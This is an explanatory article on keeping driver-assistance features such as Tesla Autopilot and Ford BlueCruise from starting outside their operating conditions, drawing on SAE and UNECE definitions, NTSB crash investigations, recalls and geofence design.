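# Keeping automated systems from starting outside their intended operating conditions

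## What it means to switch an automated system on

Many machines can do part of a person's work unaided, but only in the conditions they were designed for. A car that steers itself may need a motorway with clear lane markings. A defibrillator, which gives the heart an electric shock, needs a patient whose heart rhythm a shock can correct. Outside those conditions, a machine can do harm even when it works as designed. Much of its safety therefore depends on what it checks before starting and whether a person has to tell it to start. Driver assistance in cars is the most familiar example, and one ordinary trip raises most of the problems.

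### A motorway trip

A driver sets out from a residential street in a car with a hands-free feature that the manufacturer designed only for motorways. The feature steers and controls speed, and the driver may let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road. The driver steers by hand past parked cars and a school crossing, joins the motorway and lets the feature take over. Some miles later, cones at roadworks move traffic off the old lane markings and onto temporary ones, with people working a few feet away. The driver steers through the roadworks by hand, lets the feature take over again on the clear road beyond, and takes the wheel back to leave at the exit.

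SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, calls this a "sub-trip feature", meaning that a person has to do all of the driving for at least part of every trip. Someone or something must therefore start the feature while the vehicle is moving in traffic, which happens twice on this route.

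### Operating conditions

A feature's *operating conditions* are the roads, speeds, weather, places and user states its makers designed it for. Engineers call them the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International lists environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and road or traffic characteristics that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a driverless vehicle that may run only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a motorway feature for slow traffic in fair weather, on roads with good markings and no construction.

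When deciding whether a system should start, it makes sense to add the user's state to that list of conditions. A feature that relies on an attentive driver is as far outside its design when the driver is asleep as it is on a farm track. SAE International treats the division of work between person and machine separately from the operational design domain (ODD), which keeps its classification tidy.

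A feature has one ODD, however many conditions go into it, and it works as designed only when all of them hold at once. If the conditions are c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the car is inside the ODD when

c₁ ∧ c₂ ∧ … ∧ cₙ

is true (∧ means "and"), and a single false term puts it outside. The roadworks on the example trip lie on the same motorway as the miles before them, perhaps in the same sunshine. Only one term has changed. A *geofence*, which enforces a limit on use by comparing the car's position with a map, would catch the residential street and could easily miss the cones.

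An automated system can start outside its operating conditions, which is a *wrong start*, or be blocked from starting inside them, which is a *wrong refusal*. The manufacturer sets these conditions, and SAE International notes that revenue and risk management, as well as technical limits, can shape them. A wrong start is therefore not always dangerous, because the manufacturer may simply have chosen not to support that road.

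Conditions can also change quickly around a moving car. SAE International describes an automated motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. The feature may continue through a short stretch without them by relying on a digital map or the vehicle ahead, but it prompts the human to take over if the lines stay missing for longer. This tolerance applies to a feature that is already running, and is no reason to think the feature should be switched on where there are no lines.

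Outside the ODD, a car may also lose its means of stopping safely. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a car that drives itself up to a construction site and then calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the radio link degrades within the site, the operator cannot control the car properly. The car's own driving system cannot be relied on to bring it to a low-risk stop either, because it is outside the conditions it was designed for. They propose limiting the ODD to conditions where the car can still stop itself with acceptable risk.

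### Levels of automation

SAE International sorts driving features into levels, from 0 to 5, by what the feature does and what the human must still do. A Level 1 feature handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 feature, called *partial automation*, handles both, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. The hands-free feature on the example trip is Level 2 because the driver must still watch the road after letting go of the wheel. The newer edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), describes Level 2 more plainly as "driver support for steering AND speed" with continual supervision.

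Levels 3 to 5 are *automated driving systems*, which perform the whole driving task while active. At Level 3, a person must stay ready for a *takeover request*, a warning to resume control. A Level 4 system can bring the car to a low-risk stop if nobody responds. A Level 5 system has no ODD limits, apart from conditions in which a human couldn't drive either, such as a white-out snowstorm.

The levels apply to features rather than to cars. The same car may be at Level 0 on a residential street and Level 2 on the motorway because, as Newly Possible's plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* explains, a feature may not be engaged at a given moment, or even available. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do. SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level from the outside.

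For the matter of starting, the important break comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Levels 1 and 2 the driver determines whether and when it is appropriate to engage the feature. Level 3 and 4 features, by definition, prevent their own engagement outside the ODD. A Level 2 feature may have such a block as well, but it does not need one to count as Level 2. "Motorway-only" could therefore mean that the feature will not start in the residential street, or merely that the manual tells the driver not to start it there. (The SAE document is a classification and imposes no requirements, so this describes how engineers use the words and leaves open what the law demands.)

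### From installed to active

A car can be in several states between having a hands-free feature and driving hands-free. The most careful account of these states is in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations body that hosts negotiations on international vehicle rules.

An *installed* feature is present in the car's hardware and software, whether or not it is in use. In "off" mode it cannot assist. "On" means only that someone has requested assistance. A feature that is on is either active or on *standby*, and on standby it sends no commands to the steering or the pedals. UNECE calls a feature on standby "inactive" if it is outside its boundaries or something else prevents it from starting, and "passive" if it is inside them and nothing prevents it from starting. Most people would call a passive feature *available*.

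*Activation* is the moment the feature begins to control the machine. Earlier steps, such as buying the feature, configuring it in the setup menu or pressing a button that only puts it on standby, do not count as activation.

Suppose the feature has a map check, and the driver on the example trip presses the button while still in the residential street. The feature is now on but inactive. On the motorway it becomes available and then active. Ford's *How do I use BlueCruise?* describes an early request as part of normal use. The driver first selects adaptive cruise control, and the hands-free icon appears when the car enters an approved zone. Between request and activation, the driver can experience *mode confusion*, a false belief about whether a feature is active or what it is doing. For example, a driver who remembers pressing the button may assume that the car is steering before the feature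 has become active.

A driver who nudges the wheel to give a lorry more room is performing an *override*, which UNECE defines as a temporary intervention through the brakes, accelerator, transmission or steering. Overriding a feature is different from switching it off, though the same pedal may do either, depending on the car. Ford, for example, lists the brake among the ways to switch BlueCruise off. When the driver switches a system off, UNECE prohibits any other system that continuously steers or propels the car from taking over automatically.

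At the roadworks, a feature that detects the boundary of its operating conditions has to return to standby and notify the driver at once. When conditions are good again after the last cone, the feature could either resume by itself or wait for the driver to press the button again, and the designer has to decide which.

### Two decisions in one button

Starting an automated system involves two decisions: judging that conditions are suitable and ordering the system to begin. A driver with ordinary cruise control makes both, usually without noticing that there are two. Designers can separate them and give either one to the machine.

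Switching on an automated system involves deciding whether activation is allowed now and whether to start the system. If the machine makes the first decision, it does so by running a *permission check*. If a person makes the second, the feature starts only after a deliberate act called a *human command*. In *self-activation*, the system starts without any human command because it determines that conditions call for it.

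| Who judges the conditions | Who gives the order to start | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Driver | Ordinary cruise control |
| Machine | Driver | A hands-free feature with a geofence |
| Machine | Machine | Automatic emergency braking |
| Driver | Machine | A steering feature that the driver armed in a side street and that begins at a preset speed |

SAE International classifies ordinary cruise control as Level 0 because it does not respond to events around the car, and automatic emergency braking because it acts only for a moment. Both can still be activated, because activation requires only that a system begin to control the car.

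The last row is unusual because the driver decides in the side street that the road ahead will be suitable, and the preset speed determines only when the feature starts. Reaching that speed does not show that the road is suitable. Arming the feature is still, strictly, a human command, since nothing would start without it. But the car may act on that command several minutes later, when the driver may have turned onto a different road. Real products also combine the rows. If the driver switches on a geofenced feature before reaching the motorway, the driver gives the order in advance, and the machine checks the car's location and chooses when to start.

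At SAE International's Levels 3 and 4, the system permits engagement only within its operational design domain (ODD), and the driver decides whether to engage it. When nobody is in the driver's seat, a dispatcher gives the order instead. A single dispatch can cover a whole day of trips, so the order can come long before the vehicle reaches a particular stretch of road.

The same split applies to individual manoeuvres once a feature is running. UNECE distinguishes lane changes and other manoeuvres that the driver initiates, those that the system proposes and the driver confirms, and those that the system initiates after notifying the driver. The system may begin a manoeuvre it has proposed only if the driver confirms it, the target lane is unobstructed, and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists, among other conditions.

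### What "self-declared use" can mean

Treating the two decisions as one makes some common phrases ambiguous. "Self-declared use", for example, can mean that a system certifies its own fitness to start. UNECE's definition of active mode is close to this meaning, since it covers a system that "considers itself to be within its system boundaries" and is assisting the driver. The phrase can also mean that a user merely asserts that conditions are suitable, by pressing a button or tapping "I understand" on a screen, and the machine accepts the assertion without checking it.

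The worries are different in the two cases. A system that certifies itself may have missed the cones. A user who vouches for the road may be mistaken, or in a hurry, or may never have learned that the feature is for motorways only. Requiring both a machine check and a human command answers both worries, because neither declaration is then sufficient:

start = permission check passed ∧ human command given

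Requiring both the system's check and the driver's button press can only reduce the starts that either requirement alone would allow. It will prevent some wrong starts, but also some good ones, when a faulty check blocks a driver who is right about the road or when nobody thinks to press the button. It offers no protection when both fail together, such as when the map is out of date and the driver presses the button from habit. The check also cannot cover boundaries that the sensors cannot detect. UNECE expects some of these to exist, and manufacturers have to document them and justify why the system is safe regardless.

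This raises two design questions. The first is whether to prevent a system from starting outside its operating conditions with a permission check that the user cannot override, or with instructions that leave the judgement to the user. The second is whether every start should need a human command, or whether the system may start itself when it detects suitable conditions.

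## Enforced limits or instructions to the driver

A carmaker can state a motorway-only limit in the manual or enforce it with a permission check. Tesla long relied on the manual and on-screen warnings to govern where drivers used Autopilot, its partial automation system. Ford enforces the limit for the hands-free mode of BlueCruise. The case for enforcement rests on four claims:

1. Drivers use features in conditions where the manual tells them not to.
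2. Warnings do not reliably stop them.
3. The car can detect many of these cases before the feature starts.
4. Refusing to start costs less than the harm it prevents.

All four have to hold. If drivers followed the manual, a check would only add wrong refusals. If the car could not tell a motorway from a farm track, the manufacturer could not enforce a limit on road type. Much of the evidence comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them. Because it studies a few crashes in depth, its findings help explain how failures happen but are weak evidence of how often they do.

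### Three fatal crashes

When drivers enabled Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, Tesla told them in an on-screen message that the feature was designed for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic. The manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limits. Yet drivers could activate Autopilot on any road where it detected lane markings, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

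In May 2016 Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. A lorry coming the other way turned left across the road, and the car went under its trailer, killing Brown. The two drivers had at least ten seconds to see each other. The highway was outside the conditions Tesla had described for Autopilot because other traffic could cross it at junctions. Brown's last recorded action was to set the cruise control to 74 mph in a 65 mph zone, less than two minutes before the crash, according to Fortune's *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017).

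The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting Brown stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

A crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 closely resembled the first. A lorry pulled out of a farm driveway onto US Highway 441 without stopping, and a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under the trailer at 68 mph in a 55 mph zone. Neither the Tesla driver nor the car had reacted to the lorry, and the Tesla driver died. More than 34 roads and private driveways met the highway within about five miles.

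The NTSB again blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also cited Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. It criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, for having no way to verify that manufacturers built in such limits.

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X was approaching a left-hand exit on a divided motorway in Mountain View, California, when Autosteer moved it into the paved triangle between the exit lane and the main carriageway. The car no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated towards its set speed of 75 mph. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who had a game open on his phone, did not brake or steer, and he later died in hospital.

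The NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering into the triangle because of system limitations, along with the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. The paint along one side of the triangle had faded, and Tesla had told drivers not to use Autosteer where markings were faded. Otherwise, this was the kind of road Tesla intended the system for. A check that allowed Autopilot only on motorways would have kept it from starting on either Florida highway, but would have allowed it here.

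### Whether warnings work

Each time a driver activated Autopilot, the Tesla displayed a reminder to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The car checked for hands by sensing torque, the turning force the driver applied to the wheel. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of Brown's last trip and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds (NTSB, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026). A light touch does not always register as torque, but 25 seconds is hard to reconcile with a driver who was following the instructions.

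More instructions in the manual would probably not have helped the Mountain View driver, who already knew about the danger. Four days before his death, he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost taken him into the median again at the junction where he later crashed. The NTSB found two earlier trips on which Autosteer had pulled left, apparently near that spot, and he had corrected it within two seconds. On the morning of the crash, the car gave him two visual alerts and one audible alert to put his hands on the wheel, but none in the final 15 minutes.

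Ordinary drivers ignore this kind of instruction too. In its 2026 report, the NTSB cites a study of everyday driving with partial automation that requires hands on the wheel. Drivers received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. The NTSB concluded that directives and warnings against driver disengagement have limited effect, and that unfamiliarity with the system had not contributed to any of the partial automation crashes it had investigated.

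Most of this evidence is about whether drivers pay attention, though, while the dispute is about where they use the system. A driver who ignores "keep your hands on the wheel" might still obey "do not use this here". The Florida crashes show that some drivers ignored the second kind of instruction, but nobody can calculate how often this happens without knowing how many other Tesla owners didn't use Autopilot on such roads, or used it there without crashing.

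Tesla's warnings were also generic. Drivers saw the same list of suitable roads wherever they were, and the reminder at activation was about keeping their hands on the wheel. These crashes therefore do not show how well drivers would respond if the car warned them at activation that the road they were on had junctions. Such a warning might work better, but a car that can give it has already recognised that the road is unsuitable. The manufacturer could then either let the driver dismiss the warning or have the car refuse to start the feature.

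### What the car could already detect

According to the NTSB, by 2020 Level 2 systems could identify a car's location and the type of road it was on, and so could determine whether the road suited the system. Autopilot's rules support this, because they varied with the type of road. Autopilot held the car to 5 mph above the detected speed limit on a road without a centre divider, but allowed up to 90 mph on a divided road. The delay before a hands-off warning also depended partly on the type of road and on whether the car was in a construction zone.

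Autopilot also had a permission check. If a driver tried to start it outside its speed range, it stayed off and displayed a message that it was temporarily unavailable. Tesla therefore had a way to refuse activation and some information about the road, and it chose not to connect them. (A manufacturer needs better information to refuse activation than to adjust the timing of a reminder, because errors annoy drivers more. That is a reason to improve the map, and a weak reason to have no check at all.)

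The NTSB has urged Tesla to adopt safeguards like those General Motors and Ford use, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Opens Two Defect Investigations Into Tesla Autopilot*.

The NTSB investigated four Autopilot crashes between 2016 and 2019. A road-type check could have caught the two on roads with cross-traffic, but not the two on motorways. In one of the motorway crashes, in Culver City, California, a Tesla hit a fire engine parked across a lane. The American Automobile Association tested Level 2 systems from several manufacturers in 2018 and found that even on motorways they struggled in moderate traffic and most could not stay in lane on curves. "Many such cases" seems a fair description of what a car can detect, but it does not mean most of the danger.

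### Recommendation H-17-41 and Tesla's reply

After Williston, the NTSB issued recommendation H-17-41 to six companies that made cars with Level 2 systems: Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. It asked them to add safeguards limiting automated control systems "to those conditions for which they were designed". The five companies other than Tesla replied with the steps they were taking. In a letter to the regulator, the NTSB (2021) listed their responses as acceptable and Tesla's as unacceptable. It still classed the recommendation as open for all six, including the five with acceptable responses.

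In October 2021 the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that Tesla was the only one of the six automakers that had not officially responded to the agency's recommendations (IndustryWeek, *US officials slam Tesla over inaction on safety upgrades*). She objected that Tesla was releasing its more ambitious "Full Self-Driving" software to customers on public roads without first fixing the design shortcomings behind three fatal crashes (Krisher, 2021, *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*). If Tesla was serious about safety, she added, "I invite you to complete action" on the recommendations (Insurance Journal, 2021).

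Tesla had not formally answered the recommendation, but it had told NTSB investigators that limits on operating conditions did not apply to a Level 2 system because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It argued that drivers could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive and ready to take control.

This argument is serious, and it fits SAE International's definition of Level 2. Ordinary cruise control starts on any road, and drivers are legally expected to use it sensibly. A driver can see cones, ice and a child's football that a map does not show. If supervised automation catches some driver mistakes, confining it to motorways removes that help from roads with pedestrians and oncoming traffic, where mistakes do the most harm. After the Williston crash, Tesla said that Autopilot "significantly increases safety", citing an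 earlier government study, and NHTSA had closed its inquiry into the crash without finding a defect. Brown's family also rejected the idea that the car had killed him. In a statement quoted by Fortune, they warned that "zero tolerance for deaths would totally stop innovation and improvements".

The argument depends heavily on the words "as long as". The NTSB wrote that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail" by relying on drivers to be attentive at all times and to know where the system was meant to be used. SAE International's definition leaves that judgement to drivers, but it isn't evidence that they judge well. The comparison with cruise control is also weaker than it looks, because drivers using cruise control still have to steer, which gives them a constant reason to watch the road, and Autosteer removes that reason.

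The NTSB and Tesla ultimately disagree about whether a typical driver on a road with junctions is more or less likely to crash when using Autopilot than when steering by hand. Neither has publicly compared the two using suitable data, which would be crash rates per mile, separated by road type, for similar drivers with the feature on and off. The NTSB has explained how Autopilot contributed to deaths on such roads, but its investigations contain no such rates. The overall safety benefit that Tesla cited doesn't settle the question either, since a feature could prevent crashes on motorways and cause them at junctions. Until someone produces these figures, the NTSB has the stronger argument, partly because Tesla itself had told drivers that these roads were unsuitable.

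### The recall and the Benavides verdict

NHTSA could have settled this question by regulation but for a long time declined to. The NTSB had asked it to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers limit Level 2 systems to suitable conditions. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would act if it found a safety defect. The NTSB called this approach misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur. The NTSB had earlier suggested that the Delray Beach death might not have happened if NHTSA had acted after the Williston crash.

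NHTSA eventually used its power to investigate defects, opening an inquiry in August 2021 that cited 12 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked police and fire vehicles. According to Krisher, it asked Tesla where the system could operate. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. Tesla conceded in its recall notice that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but it did not agree with the regulator's analysis.

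The remedy was a software update that made alerts more prominent, suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, and added checks when a driver engaged or used the feature away from controlled-access highways. Tesla had accepted that the type of road mattered, but again did not block drivers from starting Autosteer on other roads.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry to examine whether the recall had been adequate. It pointed to crashes in cars that already had the update. It also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. Unlike an enforced limit, a safeguard that the driver can switch off still relies on the driver's cooperation.

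A jury in Miami considered the same issue in 2025. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, on a road that ended at a T-junction. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued, among other things, that Tesla should have prevented Autopilot from operating on a road it was not designed for. Tesla replied that McGee was solely to blame because his foot was on the accelerator, overriding the cruise control.

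In August 2025 the jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee and one-third to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, came to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal and asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, but she refused in February 2026. The jurors also heard complaints about Tesla's marketing and warnings, so the verdict can't be read simply as a ruling that carmakers must block activation on unsuitable roads. But it weakens the argument that a manufacturer has no responsibility when the driver is at fault.

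### Enforcement in 2026

In March 2026 the NTSB assessed the kind of limit it had asked Tesla for. It called the geofence on Ford's hands-free mode a beneficial safeguard because it "does not rely on driver compliance". The assessment was part of a report on two fatal crashes involving hands-free BlueCruise, both on roads where Ford permitted its use, so the NTSB knew that a geofence does not keep drivers attentive.

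However, Ford enforces the limit for only one of its two modes. BlueCruise's hands-on mode has no restriction by road type and will steer on most roads with suitable lane markings, at speeds up to 113 mph. The NTSB warned that drivers could activate this mode in more challenging and potentially unsuitable conditions, though it had played no part in the two crashes. The hands-on mode therefore leaves the choice of road to the driver, much as Autopilot did. A driver holding the wheel may be quicker to intervene, which could justify the difference, but Autopilot also required hands on the wheel, and this did not prevent the crashes in Williston and Delray Beach.

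The United States still has no federal guidelines for designing Level 2 systems, and the NTSB found that manufacturers continue to differ on whether to restrict the roads where the systems can be used or rely on the driver to decide.

In a newer inquiry, opened in September 2026, NHTSA is investigating comma.ai, which sells a device that adds automated steering and speed control to existing cars using openpilot, the company's open-source software. TechRadar's *Comma's self-driving car kit faces federal probe* reports that the device is in more than 30,000 vehicles. NHTSA knows of five crashes, which killed three people and injured eleven. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that the inquiry focuses on cars that failed to detect or respond to stopped or slow vehicles in their lane. The inquiry does not appear to address where drivers can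 engage the device, although it is at an early stage and could widen.

Some of the crashes may have involved modified versions of the software. In a fatal crash in Louisiana in February 2026, a Toyota running a third party's version called FrogPilot hit a parked police car. Infobae reports that NHTSA has not yet established which hardware and software was active in each crash. If owners can replace the software, they can also replace any permission check inside it, so a limit that the driver "cannot override" depends on the manufacturer's control over the code.

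### What a refusal costs

When a car refuses to start a steering feature, the driver, who is already at the wheel, carries on driving by hand. That makes refusal cheap compared with a fatal crash, but refusals may be very common and crashes are rare. A check is worth having when

q × d > k

where q is the share of refusals in which the car really is outside its operating conditions, d is the average harm avoided in those cases by having the driver steer by hand, and k is the average cost of a refusal. That cost includes annoyance, tiredness and any safety benefit lost when the check wrongly blocks a feature that would have helped.

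Tesla in effect argues that d is zero or negative when drivers pay attention, while the NTSB argues that d is positive because many don't. For a motorway-only check with a good map, q should be high, since few drivers whom the map places on a residential street are actually on a motorway. Nobody outside the companies can measure q, though. In 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to record when a system denies activation, along with other data. Such records would let investigators check refusals against the road and the conditions.

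Drones are the best case against enforcement, because DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer drone market, used it for years and then gave it up. Its drones would not fly in restricted zones, such as those around airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025, DJI replaced these lockouts in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss, using maps from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It had already made a similar change in parts of Europe.

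DJI's main reason was that the operator bears final responsibility for the flight, which resembles Tesla's reasoning. It also said that the FAA did not require geofencing, and that most drones now had to broadcast their identity and location, which helps the authorities find pilots who break the rules. The lockouts had also blocked people with permission to fly, including emergency services that needed to fly without waiting for an unlock.

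Critics thought the company was giving up a proven safeguard. Brendan Schulman, formerly DJI's head of policy, warned that the effect could be enormous, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. A lockout helps these pilots most, since those who know the rules and intend to follow them hardly need one. A drone collision with a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles a few days before the announcement sharpened the criticism. The lockouts were still in place at the time, so the collision is not evidence about the new policy.

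Much of DJI's complaint about wrong refusals, though strong, does not apply to cars. Whether a drone may fly near an airport depends on the location and on whether the pilot has authorisation. The lockout could check the location by itself but needed a separate unlocking process to account for authorisation, so it stopped legitimate flights as well as reckless ones. No equivalent permit makes Autosteer suitable for a road with junctions. Drones also remain subject to a legal limit if the lockout is dropped, and the police can pursue a pilot who enters forbidden airspace. A driver who uses a motorway feature on an ordinary road may be breaking only the manufacturer's instructions, so without a lockout those instructions may be the only limit.

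Counts of drone sightings cannot show whether DJI's change made flying more dangerous. The FAA receives more than 100 reports a month of drones near airports, but a witness can rarely identify the manufacturer and cannot know whether the pilot dismissed a warning. A proper test would compare how often DJI pilots entered the former lockout zones without authorisation before and after January 2025.

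## How a system is prevented from starting in the wrong conditions

To enforce a limit such as "motorways only", a carmaker has to turn it into something a computer can test while the car is moving. The permission check repeatedly compares the current situation with the operating conditions and allows activation only while every condition holds. The designer must also decide when the driver's command counts, what happens if a condition fails later, and how the feature returns control to the driver.

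### Turning conditions into tests

Engineers first replace each condition with something the car can measure, then assign it a source. A typical hands-free feature might use six:

| Condition | What the car tests | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable road | The manufacturer has approved this stretch | Satellite positioning and a map |
| Readable lane | Lines are visible on both sides and the lane is neither too wide nor too narrow | Forward camera |
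| Suitable speed | Speed is below the feature's maximum | Speed sensors |
| Tolerable weather | Rain is below a set intensity | Rain sensor |
| Working equipment | Sensors are clear and free of faults | Self-test |
| Attentive driver | The driver's eyes are on the road | Driver-facing camera |

A system may have no dedicated sensor for a condition it must check, so its designers use a proxy. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that must not drive itself in very heavy rain, but whose only rain sensor controls the wipers. Its designers treat the wipers' switch to rapid as the limit. This is acceptable because the wipers reach that setting in lighter rain than the car can handle, so the proxy errs towards refusal. In another example, a drone can fly in winds below 15 km/h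 with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but applies a single limit of 12 km/h. This simpler rule prevents some safe flights but leaves a safety margin.

Each reading also needs an expiry time. At 70 mph, a position fix that is ten seconds old describes a place about 300 metres back. If xᵢ is a reading, Rᵢ its permitted range, aᵢ its age and Aᵢ the maximum age, the check passes when, for every i,

xᵢ exists ∧ aᵢ ≤ Aᵢ ∧ xᵢ ∈ Rᵢ

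A missing reading fails the first term and a stale one fails the second, so the check treats "unknown" as "no". BlueCruise follows this rule when it checks the driver. Ford tells owners that the system may not start if a mask, hat or dark sunglasses keep the camera from finding the driver's face. Other features are less strict. Ford told NHTSA, in slides for a defect inquiry, that its adaptive cruise control keeps working when dirt blocks the windscreen camera, although it then tracks curves and detects stopped vehicles less well.

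Two sources can also conflict. Ford's cruise control can adjust to the speed limit, and it uses the camera's reading when the map shows a different limit. That makes sense for speed limits, since a temporary sign is newer than the map. A permission check should instead keep the system from starting if either source puts the car outside the system's operating conditions, because the driver is still driving and can continue.

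Near a boundary, readings may hover around the limit and repeatedly switch permission on and off. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside its operating conditions for a minimum period, or making permission harder to regain than to lose. Ford's cruise control similarly cancels when the estimated brake temperature reaches one threshold and stays unavailable until the estimate falls below a reset threshold.

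### How a geofence works

To check the road, the car estimates its position, matches it to a road or lane on the map, and looks up whether the feature may start there. Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free Level 2 feature, uses a high-precision map and satellite positioning with real-time corrections, according to GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*.

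A geofence lets a system start only on roads the manufacturer has approved, so adding roads to the approved list loosens the restriction. On GM's 2021 and 2022 models, the list covered more than 200,000 miles, all on roads with a barrier or other separation from oncoming traffic. It now covers more than 600,000 miles and, for some vehicles, includes undivided highways, according to *How to use Super Cruise*, a guide from GM's Chevrolet brand. These vehicles can therefore start hands-free steering on undivided highways, where the older models could not, even though the geofence works the same way.

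A stored map also cannot show roadworks that began this morning. The NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026), a standard for digital map data, deals with this by splitting the decision between the car and an outside server. The server combines infrastructure data, reports from other vehicles and, where needed, human supervision to mark each road or lane ALLOWED or PROHIBITED for a particular feature. The car must not activate the feature where it is PROHIBITED, and still runs its own sensor tests before starting where it is ALLOWED. The mark can depend on the time of day, which is useful for lanes that change direction at rush hour.

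This arrangement can keep the system from starting just before roadworks that the car cannot yet see, if someone has reported them and the car has received the update. If the car has no current mark for a road, it should treat the road as prohibited, for the same reason that it should refuse to start the system when a sensor reading is missing.

### States and permitted transitions

Passing the check makes a feature available, but a separate step is needed to activate it. Engineers write such rules as a state diagram, which lists a system's possible states and the permitted moves between them. A strict design for a hands-free feature needs six states. Off, available and active mean the same as before, while standby now means only that the feature is on and at least one test is failing. When *handing back*, the feature still controls the car but tells the driver to take over. In a *safe stop*,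 it brings the car to a halt because the driver has not responded.

| From | To | What triggers the move |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Standby | The driver switches the feature on |
| Standby | Available | Every test passes |
| Available | Standby | Any test fails |
| Available | Active | The driver gives the command while every test passes |
| Active | Standby | The driver takes over |
| Active | Handing back | A test fails |
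| Handing back | Standby | The car confirms that the driver has control |
| Handing back | Safe stop | The driver does not respond in time |
| Safe stop | Off | The car has stopped or the driver has taken over |
| Standby, available, active or handing back | Off | The driver switches the feature off |

Any move that is not in the table is forbidden. There are 30 possible moves between the six states. The table permits 13 of them, and only one of those leads to "active".

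The system cannot go directly from standby to active, because bypassing either the driver's command or the check would remove the protection of requiring both. If a command alone could activate the feature, a driver who was wrong about the road could start it there, as drivers did with Autopilot on the two Florida highways. If a passed check alone could activate it, the car could begin steering when the driver had not asked it to and might not have noticed.

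The two requirements must also be met at the same time, so a button press in a side street five minutes earlier does not count. In a strict design, an early press only moves the feature from off to standby.

Hawkins and colleagues use a simpler model with four states, based on whether the system is operating autonomously and whether it is inside its operating conditions. They mark two transitions as ones that "should never happen", and both involve starting autonomous operation outside those conditions. Their model does not specify who orders the start. They treat a single step from manual operation outside the conditions to autonomous operation inside them as normal, as when a driver arms a feature in a side street and it starts by itself on the motorway. A designer who wants a human command for every start has to add that rule.

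### BlueCruise

Ford's slides show BlueCruise as off, on standby, or active in either a hands-on or a hands-free mode. According to the NTSB, either mode activates only if the car detects markings on both sides of the lane and is centred between them, and the driver is looking at the road ahead and applying torque to the steering wheel. The markings, the car's position and the driver's gaze must stay within limits while BlueCruise is active, but hands-free mode requires the torque only at the start.

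Hands-free mode also requires an approved "Blue Zone" road and has a maximum cruise speed of 80 mph. Blue Zones are limited-access highways that an outside supplier has mapped in detail and that meet Ford's limits on lane width and curvature. Ford says they cover 97% of such highways in the United States and Canada. Drivers can use hands-required mode on any type of road at up to 113 mph, but it has its own limits on lane width and curvature.

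The torque requirement means the driver has a hand on the wheel when the car begins to steer, and can correct a bad start. The driver gives the human command by pressing the cruise control button, which can happen before the car reaches a Blue Zone. Applying torque isn't a command, because drivers do it whenever they steer normally. Ford also offers an optional prompt that is closer to the strict design. If cruise control is off and conditions are suitable on a motorway, the car displays a message inviting the driver to activate BlueCruise, so the car checks conditions before the driver decides.

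Ford's BlueCruise does not check whether automatic emergency braking is on, so drivers can use it with the braking system switched off. The NTSB has recommended that Ford require the braking system to be on in new vehicles. On some GM cars, starting Super Cruise turns on automatic emergency braking and forward collision alerts if the driver had disabled them. A system can therefore sometimes correct a failed condition instead of refusing to start.

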